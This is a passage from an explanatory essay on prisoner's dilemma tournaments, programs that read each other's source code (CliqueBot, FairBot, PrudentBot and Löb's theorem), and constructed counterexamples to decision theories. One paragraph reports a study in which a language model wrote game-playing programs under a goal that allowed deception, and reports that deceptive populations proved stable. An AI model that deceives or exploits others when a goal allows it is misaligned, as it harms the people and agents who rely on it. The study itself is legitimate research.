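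Larger changes do remove Tit for Tat from first place. Knight and colleagues combined the original entries with the 209 others to make a field of 272. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th, and most of the programs above it came from automated training.

Occasional mistakes also change the results. If two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and another accident can leave them both defecting for 1 point each. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random in the original field, a different program won, and Borufsen's came tenth, still ahead of Tit for Tat. They note that this test is a little unfair, because the entrants would probably have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them. In the field of 272, the best original entry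 rose to fifth with 1% of moves reversed and to third with 5%.

### Training a strategy for its opponents

If the winning strategy depends on the field, a programmer who knows the field can search for a strategy that suits it. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) did this against more than 170 opponents in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. One of their designs uses a table to choose each move based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two. These six moves can occur in 64 combinations, and the table gives a response to each. An evolutionary algorithm searched for tables with high scores. Such a table can represent Tit for Tat, so the search could have found it if nothing had scored better.

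Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds in each match. The top 11 strategies by median score were all trained. The table just described came first, and Tit for Tat never won. The trained strategies did not defect first, so they cooperated with other strong entrants, but they retaliated quickly and exploited some of the weaker ones.

The researchers trained the strategies against much the same opponents they later tested them on, so the victory is less general than it sounds. When they reversed 5% of moves at random, the winning table dropped out of the top 15. A strategy that a person had designed to cope with mistakes came first, followed by two that the researchers had trained with mistakes included. However, the table also came first in Knight and colleagues' field of 272, which included all of Axelrod's original entries, so it does have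 some strength beyond its training.

The ranking also depends on what the organiser counts. Harper and colleagues recorded how many opponents each strategy outscored in head-to-head matches. Constant defection outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents, compared with about 48 for the table with the highest total score and none for Tit for Tat. None of the 15 highest-scoring strategies was among the 15 that won the most matches. An organiser who ranked strategies by matches won, as in a chess tournament, would have put constant defection at or near the top.

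Adding a few strategies can change the winner of a small tournament. In 2011, members of LessWrong submitted 21 different strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of exactly 100 rounds, and the organiser added a random player. The winner played Tit for Tat until the opponent had defected seven times, then always defected. It also defected in the last two rounds. When the organiser added 11 strategies from readers of a personal blog, this program fell to about 15th.

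The organiser also ran an evolutionary version in which higher-scoring strategies left more copies. In the combined field, the original winner led after 100 generations. After 600, it still had 932 copies, while another program called Second Chance had 374. By generation 1,000, Second Chance had 1,374 copies, more than twice as many as its two surviving rivals combined. The winner therefore depended on when the organiser stopped the simulation.

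### Programs that could read each other's code

The 2013 LessWrong tournament came closer to a Newcomb-like environment. Each program received its opponent's source code and chose whether to cooperate or defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. A program could therefore predict its opponent by running the opponent's code.

Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to answer. Each person could submit only one entry and could not copy code from other entrants. The prize for the highest total score was half a bitcoin. The table gives one program's points for each combination of moves, where "fails" includes crashing and running out of time.

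| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Program defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Program fails | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The rules included a sample program that ran the opponent against an unconditional cooperator and cooperated only if the opponent did. A more ambitious idea was an imitator, which runs the opponent against the imitator's own code and copies the opponent's move. Two imitators would simulate each other forever, so each needs a small chance of cooperating without simulating the opponent. If that chance is 5%, a chain of simulations lasts 20 steps on average. Against an imitator, an opponent can expect either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so cooperating is usually better.

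There were 21 entries. The organiser, AlexMennen, announced in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that Margaret Sy had won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. Sy's program defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

In the comments, a reader posted the average scores from another 100 runs of the tournament. A program by an entrant called Quinn came first, after tying for seventh in the official run.

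| Entry | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated with the unconditional cooperators; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | imitated opponents that passed a test; in the official run, always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | imitated the opponent, with a trick for exploiting other imitators | 34 | 34.4 |
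| THE BLACK KNIGHT | defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.0 |
| CooperateBot | always cooperated | 24 | 26.1 |
| Sean Nolan | always cooperated | 28 | 26.1 |
| oaz | always cooperated | 26 | 26.1 |

### Why the winners won

The three unconditional cooperators show directly how much chance affected scores. Their programs behaved identically but scored 24, 28 and 26 in the official run. A cooperator gets 2 points from each opponent that cooperates, so 12, 14 and 13 opponents, respectively, must have cooperated with them. The three top random players alone would typically move a cooperator's score by about 1.6 points either way. In the reruns, the three cooperators' averages were within 0.06 points of one another.

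The official winners scored between 3.5 and 6 points more than their averages in the reruns, so chance helped them a great deal. Random play also made more sense under these rules than the averages suggest, because there was only one run and one prize. An entrant who wanted the prize had reason to prefer a program with widely varying scores to a steadier one with a slightly higher average.

The results also depended on which other programs entered. Defecting gets 1 point more than cooperating against any opponent whose move doesn't depend on the program's own move, and at least seven entrants were opponents of this kind, namely the three cooperators and four random players. Several of the remaining programs failed to punish defection. Selbram's program defected against everyone in the official run, and one commenter found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with it would always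 have cooperated with a simple program that only defected.

The top two programs in the reruns therefore did well mainly by defecting. Quinn's program did cooperate with the unconditional cooperators, to fool programs that tested opponents the way the sample program did. This gave up 3 points, one for each cooperator, but would gain 2 points for each program that cooperated instead of defecting as a result, so it would raise the program's total score if it fooled at least two.

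The Selbram program was an imitator that also checked whether opponents could reproduce their own code properly. Its author meant it to defect against random players and unconditional cooperators, but expected many more imitators to enter and cooperate with it than did. One entrant who submitted an unconditional cooperator had also made a forecast, by building a practice tournament from strategies people had discussed beforehand. Unconditional cooperation ranked fairly high there because many of the proposed programs rewarded it, but it finished near the bottom of the real tournament.

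Programming errors affected the lower places. The entrant nshepperd wrote a careful program that cooperated if doing so would lead the opponent to cooperate, but it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's standard command for running other code, as many of the more sophisticated entries did. HonoreDB removed much of their program at the last minute because parts of it did not work on the organiser's system. A third entrant noticed that their simple program cooperated with a program that always defected and defected against itself, but did not bother to change it.

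Quinn's nine-second wait exploited the time limit. An opponent that ran Quinn's code twice would need 18 seconds and fail, getting nothing instead of the 1 point it would have got by defecting. Quinn would get 1 point either way. The wait could therefore improve Quinn's rank without adding to Quinn's score, and it may even have lowered that score. HonoreDB's program ran out of time against Quinn's, but cooperated with selbram's, which always defected. If it would also have cooperated with Quinn's program had there been no wait, Quinn lost 2 points by waiting.

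Some of the differences seem to reflect better strategy. BloodyShrimp's program came fourth in the reruns, about 2 points ahead of the two random players that defected half the time. BloodyShrimp reported that it had never cooperated with an opponent that was certain to defect. But NateBot, a long and elaborate program, averaged 32.9, less than a point above the same random players. According to another participant, the people who made the most effort had focused on outwitting one another and had not prepared for so many simple opponents.

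A better program could have detected the random players by running each opponent ten times and checking whether its answers varied. The chance of getting the same answer in all ten runs is about 0.2% for a player that cooperates half the time, and about 11% for one that defects 80% of the time. Several commenters predicted that random players would do badly in a second tournament, because entrants would include such a test. The result therefore partly reflected what people in 2013 expected one another to submit.

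### Did any of the entries follow a decision theory?

None of the programs described in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* calculated expected values as CDT, EDT or FDT would. They followed rules their programmers had chosen, such as copying a simulated move. One commenter wrote that submitting a program that always defects "makes you a CDT agent", but this confuses the programmer's choice of program with the program's choice of move.

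By the time the program runs, its opponent already has its code, so its move can't affect what the opponent does. A CDT agent in the program's position would therefore defect. But the person submitting the program does affect what opponents do, because they read the code she chooses. CDT can therefore recommend submitting a program that cooperates under certain conditions, if she expects enough opponents to reward it. For the same reason, the CDT agent in Everitt and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem pays for a contract before the prediction is made. CDT, EDT and FDT would probably all recommend submitting whichever program she expected to do best in the field. A low score for constant defection would therefore have shown that the entrant had misjudged the opponents, not that CDT was mistaken.

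One commenter started but did not finish a program that came closer to applying a decision theory. It would have read the opponent's code to estimate the probability, p, that its own move could change the opponent's. If the opponent's move matches the program's, cooperating gets 2 points instead of 1. If the opponent's move is fixed, cooperating loses 1 point either way, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p is 1/2 or more. This reasoning is close to EDT or FDT because the moves match when the opponent simulates the program, rather than because the program's present move causes the opponent's. The commenter later decided that the program should have estimated how much its move would shift the opponent's probabilities.

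The rules also excluded matches between exact copies, which distinguish CDT from EDT and FDT. No program played itself, and nobody could copy another entrant's code. The three cooperators met one another only because their authors had independently thought of the same simple idea. In a match against a copy, a program that cooperated would have scored 1 point more than one that defected, a small gain compared with the effects of luck in a single run.

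The ranking could show which programs earned the most against these 20 opponents, but not how CDT, EDT and FDT compare. To compare the theories, an organiser would have to enter programs that had the same goals and the same information about their opponents, and differed only in how they evaluated their options.

### Later tournaments

In 2014, another LessWrong member ran a tournament in which programs could simulate their opponents but not read their code. They played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, and those with low total scores dropped out until the survivors tied or one remained. Of the 11 programs, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place across 1,000 repetitions. In 963 of these, the same three programs shared the victory.

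DavidMonRoBot included something much like a CDT calculation. Against opponents that did not seem to simulate others, it worked out what would happen after each possible move and chose the one that led to the most points. It played Tit for Tat against the rest. CheeseBot also checked whether defecting would lead to punishment later. Their success shows that predicting the consequences of a move helps a program score well in a repeated game, a point on which CDT and EDT do not differ.

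Language models can now write the entries. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write Python programs that could read their opponents' code. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The model then received the opposing code and the history of play, and could write a new program. This continued for ten versions in each of ten separate runs. The model was given one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where that helped.

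The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first version, and much less after that. The model could study the opposing program between versions, so it could respond by rewriting its own program instead of having that program read code during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of Tit for Tat, but they mostly became more complicated in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at one another's expense.

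Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the type told simply to maximise its payoff took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, both a wholly cooperative population and a wholly deceptive one were stable, so the result depended on the starting population. The simulation compared goals rather than decision theories, since the same model wrote all the programs and only its instructions differed.

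An organiser also decides how much the programs can find out about each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied this in prisoner's dilemma experiments. They found that selection favoured more cooperation when programs could learn more about their opponents.

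## What can be proved about programs that read each other's code?

Luck, time limits and programming errors all affected the ranking in the 2013 tournament. Mathematicians can avoid these problems by proving what programs will do instead of running them. The best-known proofs concern programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's code. With the tournament's payoffs, each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

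### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, treated the choice of program as a game. Each player submits a program, and the programs read each other and choose the moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by changing only their own program.

One such program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2 points. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

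*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this cooperation as "highly fragile", because adding a comment to one copy of the code makes the other copy defect. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each published the same idea in the 1980s, Howard in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of mathematical logic, so their two versions would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know in advance what other people would submit.

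Many other outcomes are stable too. Two programs that always defect are in program equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only her own program. Tennenholtz proved that players can reach any feasible payoffs in a program equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what she could secure if the others tried to keep her payoff down. In this game that minimum is 1 point. For example, Ann could submit a program that always cooperates with Bob's, and Bob one that cooperates with Ann's 60% of the time, giving Ann 1.2 points on average and Bob 2.4. If Ann changed her program, Bob's would defect and she would get at most 1. The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that players will cooperate.

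### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program could simulate its opponent, as the imitators in the 2013 tournament did, but it would risk an endless loop. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

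If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because each searches for a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code.

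Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, gives the answer. Suppose the axioms can prove that a statement S is true if it has a proof. Then they can also prove S itself. In symbols, the supposition is that the axioms prove □S → S, where □S means "S has a proof".

The theorem is surprising because people who trust the axioms believe □S → S for every statement S, but the axioms can prove it only for statements they can already prove. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If S is a contradiction, □S → S amounts to the claim that the axioms are consistent, so consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

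To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Suppose "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and B has a proof.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
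4. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The two FairBots cooperate because FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Reversing the moves gives a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

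Duclaux and colleagues used this symmetry to solve the open problem of what happens when FairBot plays its mirror image. They studied versions that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects.

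Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) extends this result to a FairBot that simulates its opponent instead of looking for a proof. Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 2 points from an unexploitable opponent.

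### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 points from CooperateBot, but it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot.

For the second test, PrudentBot uses Peano Arithmetic with an extra axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. It needs the extra axiom for this because an inconsistent Peano Arithmetic would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Without the axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

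The table gives the points that the program in each row gets from each opponent.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot has the highest score, or ties for it, in every column. In a tournament with only these four types, it would therefore come first or tie for first, however many of each entered.

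A program of this kind needs something like the test against DefectBot because it has to consider how its opponent treats some third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program that considers only how its opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once the program's cooperation with FairBot is provable, FairBot provably cooperates in return, as CooperateBot does, so the program cannot tell the two apart.

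*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop paper by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues on the same programs, uses an imaginary case to answer anyone who thinks FairBot is right to cooperate with a program that trusts it. A person with a cold could go out and spread the virus, and the virus could mutate and make her sicker, though it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return. This defence of PrudentBot relies on a judgement about an example, whereas the scores in the table are exact.

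### How to calculate a match exactly

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it responds to the wording of the opponent's code. Researchers can write modal agents as formulas in provability logic, which has a symbol for "it is provable that". Any match between two modal agents has exactly one solution. *Modal combat* explains that the logic is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can always find that solution.

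One procedure finds the programs' moves by working through a series of levels. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it was true at all the lower levels. The programs' rules then determine their moves at that level. Eventually the moves stop changing, and those are the moves the programs actually make. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares this kind of method to using truth tables in ordinary logic. The table shows the move of the first program named in each match.

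| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

When FairBot meets DefectBot, "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable at level 0, because every statement does. But DefectBot defects at level 0, so from level 1 on the statement no longer counts as provable and FairBot defects. PrudentBot takes one level longer to reach its final move against CooperateBot because its second test uses the extra axiom.

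LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does such calculations efficiently. The calculation uses no random numbers and never runs the competing programs, so two researchers who enter the same formulas will get the same result.

No real computer could run the competitors, because they may have to search through infinitely many proofs. A practical FairBot would have to stop at some maximum proof length. Two copies of this limited version still cooperate if the maximum is large enough, but Levine lists the required length as an open problem.

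A length limit can also make a result uncertain. Duclaux and colleagues studied length-limited programs and checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. One of their programs searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular program, and cooperates if it finds none. This program cooperates with the limited FairBot because the search fails. FairBot can cooperate in return only if it finds a short enough proof that the search fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs.

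### Why no program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot's lead depends on its opponents. Barasz and colleagues point out that no program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program there is an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Limiting the field to modal agents doesn't remove the problem. Barasz and colleagues also state that if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

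TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. It defects against FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot, so each of them scores 1 point against it, while CooperateBot scores 2. No unexploitable program can get TrollBot to cooperate, because the program would have to cooperate with DefectBot and be exploited.

Suppose each of the four programs in the earlier table plays one copy of every program, including itself. PrudentBot gets 8 points, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4. Each added TrollBot gives CooperateBot 2 more points and each of the others 1 more, so with five TrollBots, CooperateBot has 14 points and PrudentBot 13.

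Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot "arising naturally", and that PrudentBot is good enough against the opponents one might expect. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about which opponents are likely, and they say they do not know whether that judgement can be made precise. Similar constructions can also cause trouble for decision theories.

### What would favour a decision theory

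The proofs apply only to particular classes of programs and opponents, and whether a program can be exploited can depend on the class of opponents. JustBot, another program devised by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of FairBot and defects against every other program can exploit it.

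Population results also depend on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection among eight programs, including the limited FairBot, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of the sampled populations did. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium in both cases.

Barasz and colleagues developed these programs partly because they were interested in alternatives to CDT and EDT, and they compare the game to Newcomb's problem. But they answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the game assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the programs might need enormous amounts of computation.

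Even without those difficulties, a program equilibrium is about which program to submit, and CDT, EDT and FDT can all recommend submitting FairBot, just as they can all recommend submitting a conditional cooperator in the 2013 tournament. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, such conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as advice to someone playing the game, and their lesson for rational action is "not clear".

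The theories can still disagree about FairBot's move. Once FairBot has proved that its opponent will cooperate, defecting would get 3 points instead of 2. But a program that would defect after finding such a proof would not have been able to prove that an opposing FairBot would cooperate with it. The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and Löb's theorem doesn't settle it.

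These proofs would support a decision theory only if someone also argued that we should judge agents by their whole design, and defended a choice of opponents. Like the 2013 tournament, the proofs don't include programs that follow the rival theories. FairBot follows none of them, since it cooperates with CooperateBot, whose move is fixed, while CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting.

PrudentBot is closer to FDT, because it defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with a copy of itself. But suppose its opponent acts like FairBot, except that it also cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot's second test fails, so both programs defect and get 1 point each. An FDT agent that could predict this opponent's response would cooperate, and each would get 2.

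## Can a problem be built to defeat any decision theory?

For any program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Such an opponent seems unfair, so it need not rule out a best decision theory. The best theory could be one that does at least as well as its rivals in every *fair* problem, meaning one that rewards agents for what they choose or would choose, and not for the theory they use to choose it. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that no theory can meet even this standard.

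### Skalse's two boxes

Let X be any decision theory. An agent may take only one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. Before setting up the boxes, someone worked out what X recommends in this very problem. The opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it, and nothing if X permits taking it. The agent knows all this.

Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one act, which leaves three possibilities.

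| X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | A rival theory could recommend | Its followers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | the opaque box | $2,000 |
| only the opaque box | empty | $0 | the transparent box | $1,000 |
| either box | empty | $0 or $1,000 | the transparent box | $1,000 |

When X permits either box, a follower who takes the transparent one with probability p averages p × $1,000. She can match the rival by always taking it, but X doesn't require this, so following X doesn't guarantee she does as well as everyone else. If supporters of X add a special rule for this problem, they have a new theory, and someone can build a version of the problem for that theory. Someone can also build a version for a theory whose recommendations depend on the agent's initial beliefs, because whoever fills the box can take those beliefs into account.

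The rival that beats X need not be a good theory. A theory that always reversed X's recommendations would beat X on this problem, but it would also choose $1 over $10 whenever X chose $10. A problem can also be built on which the rival loses. The argument therefore shows that no theory is best on every problem, but it doesn't rank any two theories.

Every agent in this problem finds the same sum in the opaque box, so CDT's defenders cannot reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that the winners had better options. The person who fills the box only has to work out what X recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow X. They don't have to predict what the agent will choose.

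The construction leads to a contradiction when X is CDT and the agent has worked out what CDT recommends. If CDT forbids taking the opaque box, she knows it holds $2,000, so CDT recommends taking it. If CDT permits taking it, she knows it is empty, so CDT forbids taking it. Lewis found the same kind of contradiction in the idea of a predictor who rewards whatever is irrational by EDT's standard. The contradiction also arises with EDT, as long as the agent gives both acts some probability.

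The problem is consistent for CDT only if the agent is unsure what CDT recommends. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the opaque box is full. The box is then worth $600 to her, so CDT recommends the transparent box, and the opaque box holds $2,000. If she thinks the chance is 70%, the opaque box is worth $1,400 to her, so she takes it and finds it empty. In both cases she loses partly because she doesn't know what her own theory recommends.

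FDT avoids the contradiction but still loses. An FDT agent supposes that if her procedure chose the opaque box, FDT would permit that choice and the box would be empty. So she takes the transparent box, even if she can work out that the opaque one contains $2,000.

### When do two agents face the same problem?

Skalse considers the reply that followers of X and followers of a rival theory, Y, do not really face the same problem. Suppose each agent knows which theory she follows. A follower of X can reason that if she takes the opaque box, X must permit it, so the box must be empty. A follower of Y cannot draw that conclusion from her own choice. Skalse separates three senses in which two agents' problems can be equivalent:

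- *Physical*: the same states and acts are possible, each act has the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
- *Experiential*: the agents make the same observations before they choose.
- *Epistemic*: the agents give every proposition the same probability when they choose.

Followers of X and Y face problems that are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent. If comparing theories requires epistemic equivalence, Y's higher earnings do not count against X.

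That requirement also casts doubt on comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent who knows her own theory can predict that she will take one box and infer that the opaque box is probably full, while a CDT agent can infer that hers is probably empty. Since their beliefs differ when they choose, they face different problems by this standard, and the EDT agent's greater wealth doesn't show that she handled the same problem better. The comparison works only if neither agent can predict her own choice, which Skalse thinks people may find undesirable. This would be a problem for Erica, the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, who refused to be compared with Fred because he had different evidence. Chloe could refuse to be compared with Erica for the same reason.

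Another reply is that X recommends the right choice even though its followers earn less. They get $1,000 if X recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one, so recommending the transparent box is the best X can do for them. People already accept that a rational choice can turn out worse than an irrational one. For example, playing the lottery can be irrational even if the ticket wins. But bad luck can't explain the difference here, because the agent's information logically settles what is in the box. It would also be strange to call a follower of Y irrational for taking the $2,000. If that choice is rational for them, then the rational act depends on which theory the agent follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the agents face different problems after all.

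### Simulating an agent with a named theory

A LessWrong member called drnickbone made a similar argument in a 2012 post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's forerunner to FDT, and it also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The post gives Discrimination as an example of a plainly unfair problem. In it, box B is empty if the predictor detects that the agent uses TDT, and otherwise holds $1,000,000.

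It then describes a problem that looks fairer. The predictor announces that it has already simulated this problem with a TDT agent. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if the simulated agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent reasons that her choice must match the simulated agent's, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. An agent with any other theory can follow this reasoning, conclude that box B contains $1,000,000, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If box A held almost $1,000,000, the other agents would get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

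This trick does not work against every theory. If the predictor simulates a CDT agent, that agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. But the post includes another problem that a commenter generalised to any theory. There are ten boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that this agent was least likely to take, with ties going to the lowest-numbered box. A TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. All ten boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take it. With 100 boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 1%.

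Several commenters suggested that an agent could escape the problem if her program differed from the simulated one, even by a single code comment, because she could then tell that she wasn't the simulated agent and take both boxes. But an agent who pays attention to such differences risks defecting against near-copies of herself, as CliqueBot does. One commenter thought that a careful program could avoid this. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents whose programs differ only by a code comment are in symmetric positions, so each can still expect the other to choose as she does. In the box problem their positions differ, because the predictor simulated only one of their programs. Even if this works, the predictor can defeat it by not revealing the simulated code, and a problem can still be designed to defeat each exact version of the program.

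In another variant, the predictor simulates either a TDT agent or a CDT agent, depending on a coin toss, so Box B is full half the time regardless of who is choosing. The predictor treats the two theories equally, but TDT agents take only Box B and average $500,000, while CDT agents take both boxes and average $501,000.

Another commenter replied that CDT's recommendation is still a mistake, but costs CDT agents less than it costs TDT agents. If CDT recommended one box, box B would always be full and both groups would average $1,000,000, a gain of $499,000 for CDT agents and $500,000 for TDT agents. If TDT recommended both boxes, box B would always be empty and its followers would get $1,000. Whatever the other theory recommends, a theory's followers are $499,000 better off if it recommends one box. An experimenter will therefore rank CDT first when comparing the two groups' earnings, but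 TDT first when measuring how much each theory's recommendation adds to its own followers' earnings.

### Attempts to exclude these problems

Yudkowsky had already proposed that a problem is fair if it is *decision-determined*, meaning that the agent's reward depends on what she does or what others predict she will do, and not on how she reaches her decision. This test excludes Discrimination and allows Newcomb's problem. But it also allows the problem with the simulated TDT agent and Skalse's boxes, in which each act earns the same reward whoever performs it. These rewards depend on the agent even less than those in Newcomb's problem, because no prediction of her own choice affects them. So a definition that only limits how rewards may depend on the agent will allow both problems if it allows Newcomb's problem.

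One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* objected that the TDT agent faces a harder problem because all the other agents know they are not the simulated agent. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory she uses, not because of any choice she makes. Another commenter agreed that this was unfair but pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition does not capture the unfairness.

Greene requires that the conditions for reward not refer essentially to the agent's decision theory, a property called "theory-extensionality". A problem that lacks it is like a flu trial in which someone poisons all the treated patients and nobody else. The placebo would do better, but that wouldn't show that the treatment was ineffective. Newcomb's problem meets the requirement, but Discrimination does not. Skalse's boxes also meet it, at least when read literally, because the person who fills them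 refers to X but doesn't need to know which theory the agent uses. The same is true of a predictor who simulates a TDT agent.

Greene also requires accurate beliefs and unlimited thinking, and an agent with both will know what is in Skalse's opaque box. That leads to a contradiction if X is CDT or EDT but not if X is FDT, so Greene's conditions seem to rule out this counterexample only for the first two theories. Greene still suspects that no theory is the most effective in every appropriate problem.

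A stricter rule would exclude any problem whose rewards refer to a particular theory, whether or not the agent follows that theory. This would exclude both troublesome constructions, but it is hard to apply. A programmer can replace the name "TDT" with a few hundred lines of code, and it may not be obvious that running the code simulates TDT. The rule would also exclude ordinary games, such as a prisoner's dilemma against someone who follows CDT, because the agent's payoff depends on what CDT recommends to her opponent.

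Defenders of CDT could instead propose that every agent must find the same contents in the boxes. The table compares these requirements, and its last row covers epistemic equivalence between agents who know their own theories.

| Requirement | Discrimination | Newcomb's problem | Simulated TDT agent and Skalse's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards depend only on actual or predicted choices | excluded | allowed | allowed |
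| Rewards make no essential reference to the agent's own theory | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Rewards make no reference to any particular theory | excluded | allowed | excluded |
| All agents find the same contents | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| All agents have the same beliefs | excluded | excluded | excluded |

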